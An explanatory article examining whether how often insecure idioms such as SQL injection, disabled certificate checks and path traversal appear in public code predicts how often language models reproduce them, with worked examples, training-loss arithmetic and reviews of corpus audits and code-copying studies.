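# How the prevalence of flawed code in training data predicts what a language model writes

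## The question, and how a model learns from code

Language models learn to write software mostly from public code, much of which has security holes. The usual explanation for insecure machine-written code is therefore that models imitate what they were trained on, so the more often a mistake appears in public code, the more often a model will make it. Researchers can test this by comparing how common a flaw is in the training data with how common it is in the model's code.

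Take a small Python function that looks up a user by name. Databases take their instructions in a language called SQL, and one way to write the function is to paste the name straight into the SQL text:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name)
    return cur.fetchone()
```

For `alice` this works perfectly well. But a stranger filling in a web form can type anything, and Python's *gh-96250* (2022), a correction to the language's own documentation, gives an input that breaks this kind of query: `' OR TRUE; --`. The database then receives

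```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The attacker's quote mark closes the string early, `OR TRUE` makes the condition hold for every row, and the two dashes turn the leftover quote mark into a comment. The function returns the first user in the table, whoever that is. The secure version is no longer than the insecure one:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?", (name,))
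    return cur.fetchone()
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder, and the program sends the name separately as a parameter. The database treats the name only as data, so if the input is hostile, it simply searches for a user with that text as their name.

The hole in the first version is an SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of over 900 kinds of weakness kept by the American non-profit MITRE. *pyscg-0010*, a secure-coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), cites a description of the attack from 1998. SQL injection still came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up one place from the year before. That ranking draws on 39,080 records of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The joined string is therefore an insecure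 idiom, a common way of coding a task that leaves a security hole, and its remedy is old and well documented. The training data of a model that learns from public code almost certainly includes both the idiom and the remedy.

### What training optimises

A code corpus is a very large collection of source files, most of it scraped from sites such as GitHub where programmers publish their work. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes two that developers have used openly. The first version of The Stack holds 6 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages. The Pile is mostly ordinary text but includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub and another 32 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus for Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered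 the first GitHub Copilot. The researchers started with 54 million public repositories and ended with 159 gigabytes of Python. Their filters removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but did not check for security flaws.

The model learns from such a corpus to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in *Speech and Language Processing*. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then takes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This number is the cross-entropy loss, and it is larger when that probability was lower. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this across the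 corpus.

The two versions of `find_user` are identical up to `WHERE username = `. After that the insecure one continues with a quote mark and the secure one with a question mark. (Real models may cut the text into tokens a little differently, which doesn't matter here.) Suppose that 70% of the functions in the corpus that begin this way go on with the quote mark, and that nothing earlier in the text gives away which version is coming. If the model assigns the quote mark a probability *q* and the question mark the rest, its average loss at this point is

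$$L(q) = -0.7\,\log q \;-\; 0.3\,\log(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 if the model splits the probability evenly, and to 1.39 if the model is nearly certain of the quote mark, at *q* = 0.99, because the loss is so large in the 30% of cases where the quote mark does not come next. Whatever the share in the data, the model minimizes its loss by reproducing it.

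Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the outputs to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. If multiplying those probabilities by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. A model at a minimum must therefore give that group of outputs about as much total probability as it has in the data, a property they call calibration. They also list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error in language models, but they regard it as self-evident and do not treat it formally.

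The 70% is a share of *like contexts*, not of the whole corpus, so database lookups might make up one file in a thousand without changing the answer. The context is all the preceding text, not just the line in question. For example, Python's documentation prints a joined query under the comment "Never do this -- insecure!". A count of joined queries would include that one, but a model could learn from it that joined queries follow warnings.

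The derivation also leaves out how a model generalises. Long stretches of code seldom recur exactly, so the model has to draw on similar contexts, and the trained network determines which contexts count as similar. The loss function favours frequency matching, where the model chooses each alternative as often as it occurs in similar contexts, but experiments are needed to establish whether real models do this.

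### Sampling and later training

To generate code, the software running the model picks one token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely until, close to zero, the result is greedy decoding. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the most likely word has a probability of 44% at temperature 1, 59% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.1.

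A model that has learned the 70% share exactly will write the flaw in `find_user` in about seven of ten samples at temperature 1, and in all ten under greedy decoding. A measured rate of insecure output therefore depends partly on the sampling settings. People who test code models tend to use low temperatures because these give the best single answers. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for one mid-sized version of Codex.

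What a model writes also depends on any training that follows pretraining, the long initial run over a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, and even a modest set can change the model's output substantially. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex again, on correct solutions to problems drawn from a pool of about 50,000, the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

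Today's assistants usually go through two further stages after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. It minimises the same cross-entropy loss, so the arithmetic above also applies to the new data. In preference alignment, people usually mark one of two answers as better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely without pushing the model to match any frequency. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The case for frequency matching is therefore clearest for a model that has only been pretrained, which few programmers use directly.

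### Scoring security and ability

Researchers mostly find flaws in bulk with static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents one rule of its analyser CodeQL. The rule flags code in which user-provided data can reach a database query without sufficient cleaning, so it would flag the first `find_user` wherever `name` comes from a web request. The same page also marks as bad a query that looks secure at a glance because it passes a parameter, but that has quote marks typed by hand around the placeholder.

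Simpler tools miss more flaws. In OpenSSF's guide, the Python analyser Bandit reports a query built by joining strings, with low confidence, but misses the same query when it is split over two lines. Such misses affect counts in both the training corpus and the model's output, and they may not cancel out. If models tend to write the query on one line where people often split it, Bandit will make the models' code look worse than the code they were trained on. Ji and colleagues add that many results are not directly comparable because studies use different analysers, languages and prompts.

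A security score should also be paired with a measure of coding ability. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs to complete, each chosen because it could lead to one particular weakness, and checked for only that weakness using CodeQL and manual inspection. They did not check whether the completed programs worked, so a model could improve its score by writing code that does nothing.

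The standard measure of ability comes from Chen and colleagues. They wrote 164 Python problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each, and counted a problem as solved only if the model's code passed all of its tests. Their pass@1 score is the share of problems solved by a single answer, which they estimated by drawing 200 answers per problem and averaging the fraction of correct answers over the problems. Tests of this kind miss the flaw in `find_user`. Both versions pass a test that looks up `alice` and checks that the result is Alice's record, so a study of remedies has to report a score for flaws as well as one for ability.

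### The "bad habits" hypothesis

The idea that models learn to write insecure code from their training data dates back to the first AI coding tools. When GitHub released Copilot in 2021, it warned that public code contains insecure patterns and that the tool might reproduce them (quoted by Pearce and colleagues). That same year, Chen and colleagues offered a simple mental model in which Codex "can pick up 'bad habits' from its training data."

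Chen and colleagues tested Codex on encryption code. Using five prompts that asked for keys or cipher settings, they generated about 30,000 samples and counted as clearly insecure any RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits and any use of the AES cipher in its weak ECB mode. Codex models of various sizes made these choices in a significant fraction of cases, and larger models were not reliably better. Nobody counted how often short keys and ECB mode occur in the 159 gigabytes of training code, so the models may have produced them more often than the training code does, less often, or at the same rate. Chen and colleagues did call for a similar comparison, between the popularity of software packages in Codex's output and their popularity in its training data.

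Later writers have often stated the hypothesis as settled. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) says that because insecure patterns are common in public repositories, models are most likely to produce code that works but is insecure. *Broken by Default* (2026) is more careful. It reports that models repeatedly failed to guard memory allocations in C against overflow, notes that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks such guards, and takes this to suggest a training-data effect. The inference is reasonable, but it is still drawn from the models' output. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on data quality and generated code and concluded that few studies isolate one property of the data while holding the model and its settings constant. Developers' silence about their training sets also makes it harder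 to trace an output to its source.

The hypothesis really bundles together three questions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Does frequency predict reproduction? This is a matter of correlation: whether the idioms that are insecure more often in the corpus are also insecure more often in the output.
- Is the link causal? Here someone has to change the data and train again. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, did this on a small scale, with one model trained on a Python corpus and another on only those functions in which a static analyser had found nothing wrong.
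- Can developers weaken the link without losing ability? A function with a joined query also teaches a model Python syntax, sensible names and how to talk to a database, and deleting it deletes those lessons too.

Three things other than frequency could explain why a model writes flawed code. The first is unstated requirements, since a programmer who asks for a user lookup without mentioning attackers may get only what the request specified. *Broken by Default* gives this partial support. Explicitly asking for secure code helped by only 4 percentage points on average, even though the models caught 70 of 89 flaws when they reviewed code afterwards. The second is the surrounding code. Chen and colleagues expected a model to continue insecure code with more insecure code even if it could write secure code. But *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, showed models either 200 vulnerable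 functions or the patched versions, and the patched versions did not lead to fewer reproduced flaws. The third is later training, which could make flaws more or less likely. People grading answers might favour short code that runs, including code that joins strings, while fine-tuning on vetted solutions might suppress an idiom that pretraining had made likely.

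## Counting flaws in a training corpus

There are three ways to measure how common a flaw is in training data, for comparison with the model's code. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 functions, 10,000 of them query a database, and 6,000 of those do so insecurely, by joining strings. The flaw's raw count is 6,000, and its share of all functions is 0.6%. Its conditional prevalence, which is the insecure share of only the code that does the same task, is 60%.

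The corpus share is the conditional prevalence multiplied by how common the task is:

$$\frac{6{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} \times \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.6\% = 60\% \times 1\%.$$

A low corpus share can therefore mean that programmers usually do the task securely, or only that they seldom do it.

When someone asks a model for a database lookup, the 60% share among queries is the relevant figure, because training favours matching the share in similar contexts rather than in the whole corpus. Adding a million functions that sort lists or draw charts would halve the corpus share, to 0.3%, but the share among queries would still be 60%. The corpus share would apply to a model that wrote functions at random rather than on request.

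Measuring flaws as a share of the whole corpus can also make very different flaws look alike. If 60,000 functions in the same corpus fetch a web page and 6,000 of them switch off the check of the site's security certificate, that flaw is also in 0.6% of the corpus. But frequency matching predicts it in 10% of the relevant answers, compared with 60% for joined queries. The raw count is still useful because it shows how much evidence the model had. If the corpus held only ten queries and six were joined, the share would also be 60%, but a model learns very little from ten examples.

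Conditional prevalence depends on what counts as the same task. A query whose text is entirely fixed needs no placeholder and cannot be injected. If 2,000 of the 10,000 queries are like that, the share that join strings is 75% among the rest. The share can also differ by setting. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 queries in web applications join strings, and 5,700 of the 9,000 in private scripts do. A model that can use the surrounding code to tell the two settings apart could learn 30% for one and 63% for the other, and the overall 60% would fit neither exactly.

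### Known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2

One way to find flaws in a corpus is to check whether somebody later fixed them. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, did this for The Stack v2, the successor to the open corpus The Stack. Their unit is the blob, the exact contents of one version of a file. The version-control program Git computes a fingerprint of each blob, so they could look up 582.9 million fingerprints in World of Code, an archive of public version histories with over 26 billion blobs. They counted a version as buggy if the message for a later change to the file contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as vulnerable if the message contained a CVE number.

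They found that 17.30% of the blobs had a newer version, and that for 17.31% of those the change was a bug fix. The paper's abstract then gives a figure of 2.36% for known CVEs, which a quick reader could take for a share of the corpus. It is a share of the bug-fixed blobs: in a sample of changes, fixes had altered 877,811 blobs, and 20,765 of these had a fix that named a CVE. As a share of the whole corpus, that is

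$$17.30\% \times 17.31\% \times 2.36\% \approx 0.07\%.$$

The Stack v2 also comes in a smaller edition, with near-duplicates removed and further filters applied. The team checked all 87.2 million blobs in this edition and found that 19,944 of them, about one in 4,400, had later been changed in a fix naming a CVE. The fixes named 6,947 different CVEs, so thousands of known vulnerabilities remained after the cleaning.

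Both figures could be too low or too high. They could be too low because a vulnerability that nobody noticed has no fix, and about 58% of the blobs in the full corpus were first versions that nobody ever changed. Most vulnerabilities also never get a CVE number, because the catalogue covers particular products and will not include a joined query in a student's abandoned project. The figures could be too high because a programmer who fixes a vulnerability often changes other files in the same commit (a saved set of changes in Git). The 845 commits in the sample that named a CVE altered about 25 blobs each on average, and probably not all of those blobs were vulnerable. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 supposed bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes.

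The larger problem for predicting a model's behaviour is that the 6,947 CVEs are thousands of separate mistakes, many of them specific to one program. The count shows that this training corpus contains vulnerable code, but not how often any insecure idiom appears in it. The researchers also assumed that the vulnerable code affects models, without testing whether it does.

### Why analysers disagree

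Static analysers can count idioms directly, but the totals depend heavily on the tool. *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques* (Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) ran two analysers on the Python code in three training sets. Pylint looks for likely errors and poor style, and Bandit looks for security problems.

| Training set | Samples | Flagged by Pylint | Flagged by Bandit |
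|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGlue (functions from GitHub) | 251,820 | 97% | 5% |
| APPS (solutions to programming puzzles) | 117,232 | 69% | 2% |
| Code Clippy (files from GitHub) | 139,655 | 39% | 10% |

Even the ranking depends on the tool, with Code Clippy the cleanest of the three under Pylint and the least secure under Bandit. Part of the reason is that Bandit could not parse 53% of the Code Clippy samples, many of which were documents or notebooks instead of Python programs. If only the samples it could parse are counted, the share that Bandit flags rises from 10% to 22%.

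In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) flagged 4.98% of 4.4 million Python functions, far below Pylint's total. They used a third analyser, Semgrep, after running all the code through an automatic formatter. They attributed the difference to Pylint's warnings about bad indentation and long lines, which a formatter removes, but this explains only part of it. The most frequent message in the ranking by Siddiq and colleagues, just ahead of bad indentation, was "undefined variable", which no formatter can fix. It appears because whoever built the training set cut functions out of their files without the lines that defined the names. Semgrep also checked for different problems. Of its 686 rules, 582 concerned security, but only a fifth of the functions it flagged, or about 1% of the corpus, had a security issue.

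Two audits can also agree because they ran the same tool on much the same code, in which case neither confirms the other. Xia and Alalfi found that Bandit flagged 6% of the functions in their Python corpus, close to the 5% for CodeXGlue, but they drew their corpus from CodeSearchNet, and CodeXGlue is a filtered version of the same collection. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) used a different analyser, SonarQube, and found over 200,000 "code smells", or signs of poor design, in CodeSearchNet's 450,000 Python functions. That total cannot be converted into a share of functions, because one function can have several smells.

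A figure for security warnings alone still mixes very different problems. Three quarters of Bandit's warnings in Code Clippy, and over half of those in CodeXGlue, were about `assert`, a statement that stops a program when a condition is false. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so they are a poor way to enforce a security check, but most are harmless. The 5% figure for CodeXGlue is therefore almost useless for estimating how often its programmers build queries by joining strings.

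### False alarms, misses and missing context

An analyser's total can be corrected if two things are known. One is its precision, the share of its warnings that are right. The other is its recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds. Then

$$\text{true share} = \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Researchers usually measure only a scanner's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Siddiq and colleagues checked 380 of Bandit's warnings by hand and judged 345 correct (91%). If Bandit flags 5% of the functions in a corpus, the true share of flawed functions would be 4.6% if Bandit found every flaw, 9.1% if it found half of them, and 18% if it found a quarter. To learn which figure is right, researchers would have to look for flaws in a large sample of the code that Bandit did not flag. Improta and colleagues likewise checked 400 of Semgrep's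 warnings and confirmed 97.75% of them, but this doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed.

High precision can also mean less than it appears to. Pylint scored 384 out of 384 in the same hand check, even though many of its warnings were about undefined variables that the original files did define. Those warnings counted as correct because the variables were undefined in the fragments Pylint checked.

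Fragments are a bigger problem for security, because many flaws depend on code elsewhere. The joined-string version of `find_user` is dangerous if `name` comes from a web form and harmless if the only caller passes a fixed word. A function that deletes an account may be safe because its callers check the user's permissions first, or unsafe because they don't. Neither an analyser nor a person labelling the code can distinguish these cases from the function alone.

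*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the collections that researchers use to train and test flaw detectors, where labels matter most. Of 41 collections of code samples, only three kept the code in the unit in which people deploy it. The paper cites earlier audits that found label accuracy below 60% in widely used collections. It also cites a large benchmark in which the supplied code was not enough to reliably identify about one CVE in six. Many of these labels come from security fixes, as in the audit of The Stack v2. Although these collections were made for detection rather than for training code generators, anyone who audits a training corpus with the same methods should expect similar errors.

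### The missing denominator

None of the audits above gives a conditional prevalence, although the theory depends on that measure. The main obstacle is that analysers have rules for bad code, and their users have little reason to count the good code. To get the 60% in the worked example, an auditor needs a second detector that finds all 10,000 queries, including the 4,000 secure ones.

Existing rules can be misleading. Python programs can start another program through the system's command shell, which could let an attacker add commands, or directly, which is safer. Bandit warns about both, but gives the direct method a lower severity. An auditor who counted every warning as a flaw would conclude that programmers always do this task insecurely.

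*WildCode Revisited* (2025) shows that a conditional count is feasible, though for code that ChatGPT wrote rather than for a corpus. It selected 264 conversations whose code referred to hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and applied 50 rules for insecure uses of them. Of these conversations, 54 (about a fifth) triggered at least one rule. It also applied 42 rules for injection to 970 conversations containing SQL. The method would also work on an open corpus, but auditors would still have to decide which uses to group together, since an old hash function such as MD5 is unsafe for storing passwords but adequate for detecting accidental changes to a file.

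Outdated code is easier to count this way because obsolete functions often have named replacements. One study described in the review by He and colleagues counted calls to both in public repositories, then looked for the obsolete calls in models' completions. Security flaws in training data have had less attention, and only 13 of the 114 papers in that review dealt with them.

There is also little pressure to count flaws. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* points out that no widely adopted standard requires the makers of code corpora to screen for known weaknesses or document how common they are. Major developers keep their data sources secret for commercial reasons, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, so published audits by outsiders cover open corpora, which may differ from the training data of the most widely used models.

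### AI-written code in new corpora

Public code is also changing, because models now write much of it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and applied it to over 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, dates this figure to the end of 2024 in its summary, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*.

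The share has probably grown a lot since. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, an AI agent wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Outsiders' counts based on visible traces, such as an assistant's name in a commit, are lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found such traces in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI projects by the middle of the year, and treats that as a minimum. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used commits attributed to AI to collect 302,600 AI-written changes from 6,299 public repositories, and the number of these changes rose sharply from mid-2025. None of these figures gives the AI-written share of a corpus, because they count different things and a pull request may never become part of the project.

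AI-written code can raise or lower the prevalence of a flaw in a training corpus, depending on how the assistants write. Suppose people join strings in 60% of their database queries, and AI writes 30% of the queries in a new corpus. If the assistants always join strings, conditional prevalence in the new corpus rises to 72%. If they always use placeholders, it falls to 42%. Human review could remove some flaws before they reach a corpus, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that pull requests with more evidence of automation generally received less review. However, the difference in review between ordinary contributors' AI and non-AI pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor.

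AI-written code also makes it harder to interpret a match between a model's output and its training corpus. If an insecure idiom is common in both, the model may have learned it from code written by programmers or by earlier models. Counting only code from before 2021, when Copilot came out, would largely avoid this problem. But a current model has also learned from later code, so the count might not describe its training data.

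## How copying spreads a flawed snippet

A flaw can be common in a corpus because many programmers made the same mistake, or because one programmer made it and many others copied the code. Copying makes a flaw's prevalence depend on which snippets are popular. Suppose 100 programmers each write a database lookup, and 60 of them build the query by joining strings, which is insecure. If one of those 60 lookups then appears in a popular tutorial and 900 people paste it into their projects, the insecure share rises from 60% to 96%.

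Programmers copy a lot of code. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 122 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of these, 79% had copied code from the site within the past month, and about half did so without naming the source.

### Types of clone and how to find them

A clone is an exact or altered copy of another piece of code. Researchers usually distinguish four types, shown here for the insecure version of `find_user`.

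| Type | What differs from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: identical | Only spacing and comments | Someone pastes the function and adds a comment |
| 2: renamed | Names and constants too | `find_user` becomes `get_account` and `name` becomes `login` |
| 3: edited | Some lines too | Someone adds a line that logs each lookup |
| 4: same behaviour | Possibly everything except what the code does | Someone builds the same SQL text with `+` and reads the row in a loop |

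Code that only behaves the same may not be a copy at all, since two programmers can solve a problem the same way independently.

Most detectors begin by discarding whatever a copier is likely to change. A token-based detector splits the code into tokens, drops comments and spacing, and replaces each name and constant with a neutral symbol. The original function and a renamed copy then give the same sequence. The detector also accepts pairs that share only most of their tokens, so that it can find edited copies.

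A syntax-tree detector parses code into trees and looks for matching branches. Each tree has a function at the top, its statements below it and the parts of each statement below that. If one copy of a function has an extra logging line, its tree gains a branch but the others stay the same, so the two functions still match. Some detectors instead build a dependency graph, which records which instructions use the results of which others, so they can match code even after somebody has reordered the lines.

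These comparisons are slow, so the largest searches use hashes. The detector computes a short fingerprint of each file and looks it up in a table, and each lookup takes about as long with a billion files as with a thousand. But changing even one space changes the fingerprint, so hashing whole files misses every altered copy. Hashing the neutral tokens instead would find renamed copies too.

### Telling a vulnerable copy from a patched one

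Security fixes are often tiny. The secure `find_user` differs from the insecure one in a single line, so it counts as an edited clone. A detector loose enough to find edited copies of flawed code will therefore also find copies of the fixed code, and researchers need another check to separate them.

One option is to search for the fix. A popular C++ snippet in the study by Verdi and colleagues makes a random string by repeatedly picking from a list of 62 letters and digits. C++ stores an invisible end marker after the last character, so the list's size is 63, and the function occasionally picks the marker by mistake. Subtracting one from the size fixes this. The researchers recognised corrected copies by looking for the call to the random-number function followed by `)-1)`, and wrote similar keyword rules for other snippets. On 296 test files, their rules found 223 of the 252 vulnerable ones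 but also flagged 34 of the 44 that were not vulnerable, so the method was good at finding copies but poor at recognising patched ones.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues looked for copied snippets by comparing dependency graphs, which can be identical for secure and insecure code. In Java, for example, a program that asks for the cipher `AES` gets the weak ECB mode by default, while one that asks for `AES/GCM` gets a secure mode, but both have the same graph. The researchers therefore also required the suspected copy to contain every constant and every call to a security function in the snippet. This excludes most patched copies, but also vulnerable copies in which someone changed a constant, such as a hard-coded password.

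When a project has fixed a flaw, its version history can help show which copies in other projects still have the flaw and which have the fix. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, started from the commit that fixed a vulnerability. They listed the fingerprints of every earlier version of the file that could contain the flaw, and of every later version, which should contain the fix. Then they searched World of Code, an archive of public version histories, for files on the first list and checked which version each project had now. Some projects had a version on neither list because somebody had edited the file. They checked ten of these by hand for one vulnerability, and eight had the fix and two did not.

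The most direct way to check a copy for the flaw is to run the program and attack it. This works even when the copy looks nothing like the original, but each flaw needs its own attack, and the program has to start.

### From Stack Overflow into apps and projects

Fischer and colleagues collected every Android post on Stack Overflow up to March 2016 and extracted 3,834 distinct snippets that used security functions. They labelled 1,360 by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest, which gave 1,161 insecure snippets in total. They then searched 1.3 million free apps from Google's store for all the snippets. About 15% of the apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

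Their counts by task show how copying can change the balance between secure and insecure code. The second column below covers only the snippets posted in answers, which the researchers labelled by hand.

| Task | Insecure share of snippets in answers | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 64% (277 of 431) | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 84% (159 of 189) | 21,239 | 19,452 |
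| Random numbers | 97% (29 of 30) | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 22% (13 of 59) | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 4% (14 of 392) | 14 | 4,012 |

If programmers had copied snippets at random, the insecure share of copies would be close to the insecure share of snippets. For shared-key encryption, the share fell from 84% of snippets to 52% of copies. For encrypted connections, it rose from 64% of snippets to nearly 100% of copies, almost entirely because of one snippet. Android apps use a trust manager to decide whether to accept a site's security certificate. The snippet supplies a trust manager whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate and an attacker on the network can impersonate the site. This snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941.

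However, this snippet is also the weakest evidence of copying. Its methods are empty, so the detector could compare only their names, which Java fixes. Anyone who switches off the check this way writes almost the same code, whether or not they have seen the post. The number of secure apps is also too low, because an app that simply keeps Android's default check contains no snippet to find. The ratio of 183,268 to 441 is therefore not a conditional prevalence. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the code came from Stack Overflow, but point out that snippets with more views were in more apps.

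Snippets with a security warning in the comments also appeared in more apps than snippets without one. This is probably because popular answers attract both more copies and more critics, not because warnings encourage copying. Insecure answers with a warning averaged about 16,500 views, compared with 10,000 for those without. Still, the warnings did not stop people from copying the code, since the empty trust manager had warnings too.

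Verdi and colleagues had better evidence of where the code came from because they only considered answers whose web address appeared in a file on GitHub, usually in a comment crediting the source. They began with 72,483 C++ snippets, many of them duplicates. After grouping exact clones, they reviewed the remaining 2,056 by hand and judged 99 vulnerable. That is about one in 700 of the original collection but one in 20 of the distinct snippets, so the apparent prevalence depends heavily on how researchers treat duplicates. The judgements were also difficult, and before discussion the three reviewers' agreement scored only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

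On GitHub, 2,859 files link to the answers containing the 99 snippets. The paper's abstract reports this as the number of projects that reused the snippets, but it is a count of files, and a file can cite an answer without using the flawed part. The keyword rules found the flawed code in 287 files, and a manual check showed that 34 had since corrected it and 253 had not. The real number of copies is probably higher, since many people copy without a link. When the researchers reported 174 cases to the projects, only 15 people replied. None of them disputed the flaws, but eight chose to leave the code unchanged because they did not expect it to be exposed online.

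Fixing the original post does not fix the copies. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for outdated versions of 1.5 million snippets. Koltermann (2024) summarises the work in *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* and reports that security updates to a snippet often never reach the software that uses it.

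The posts keep changing, so these counts can also go out of date. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. For instance, vulnerable snippets had become proportionally more common in C and C++. The findings of Fischer and colleagues held up, perhaps because few visitors know enough cryptography to correct the posts.

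### Vulnerable files that nobody updates

Programmers also copy whole files, often by pasting an entire library into a project. If the library's developers later fix a vulnerability, the copies keep it until somebody updates them. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus call these remaining vulnerabilities orphan vulnerabilities and traced four of them. The most widespread was in libpng, a library for reading PNG images, whose developers fixed it in August 2017. More than three years later, 63,441 projects still had a version from before the fix, and only 458 had replaced theirs with a fixed one. Another 20,274 had edited the file in some other way.

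The researchers narrowed the 63,441 to 1,457 independent, active projects by removing projects with no changes in the past 18 months, forks (copies of a whole project) and other duplicates. They offered a patch to 82 of the 1,457. Seven accepted it, and one upgraded the library instead.

Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a different outcome. In 2021, seven years after the fix, 3,156 projects that once had the vulnerable file had a fixed version, and only 121 were still vulnerable. All but eight of those 121 had been inactive since before the fix. Publicity may explain much of the difference, but the study covers too few flaws to test this.

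*Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain* (Reid, Rahkema and Walden, 2023) repeated the exercise with 3,615 vulnerabilities, leaving out ordinary forks. Other projects had copied 83% of the vulnerable files, producing about 3.04 million copies in 719,131 projects. Of these copies, 94.4% had never changed and only 3.3% had been replaced by a fixed version. The remaining 2.3% had been edited, but the researchers could not tell whether the edits had removed the flaw.

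The method inflates the total by counting every version from before a fix as vulnerable, including versions older than the flaw. But it also misses some copies, because it only finds exact copies of whole files. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a study of copying across open-source projects, notes that counts of this kind miss even slightly modified files.

The number of copies also varied widely. Of the vulnerable files that had any copies, 305 had exactly one and 380 had over a thousand. One flaw in Fat Free CRM, a program for managing customer contacts, had 87,808 copies. A flaw may therefore be common in a corpus because one mistake in a popular project was copied many times, so its frequency there is weak evidence of how often programmers make that mistake.

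Abandoned copies matter less to users than active ones, but a model can still learn from them because they are public. The typical project in the 2023 study had one author and seven commits, and most had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Jahanshahi and Mockus expected to find vulnerable files in The Stack v2 because of orphan vulnerabilities, and they did find them.

Like many CVEs, though, the libpng flaw is specific to one program, and few people ask an assistant to write a PNG reader. A flawed snippet copied for an ordinary task is more likely to affect a model's everyday output.

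### The file server from 2010

One such snippet is a small file server for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced it across GitHub. In outline, it works like this:

```javascript
http.createServer((req, res) => {
  const wanted = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
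  res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
}).listen(8080);
```

The server takes the path from the web address, adds it to the name of its own folder and sends back the file it finds there. If the folder is `/home/myapp` and a visitor asks for `/logo.png`, the visitor gets `/home/myapp/logo.png`. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a request for `/../../etc/passwd` goes up two folders and returns the computer's list of user accounts. This attack, called path traversal, can expose any file that the server program has permission to read.

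The oldest copy the researchers found is a 2010 gist, a snippet shared on GitHub. In 2012 a developer commented that it was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but somebody tested the code and declared it safe. Someone who repeated the warning in 2018 was told they had misunderstood.

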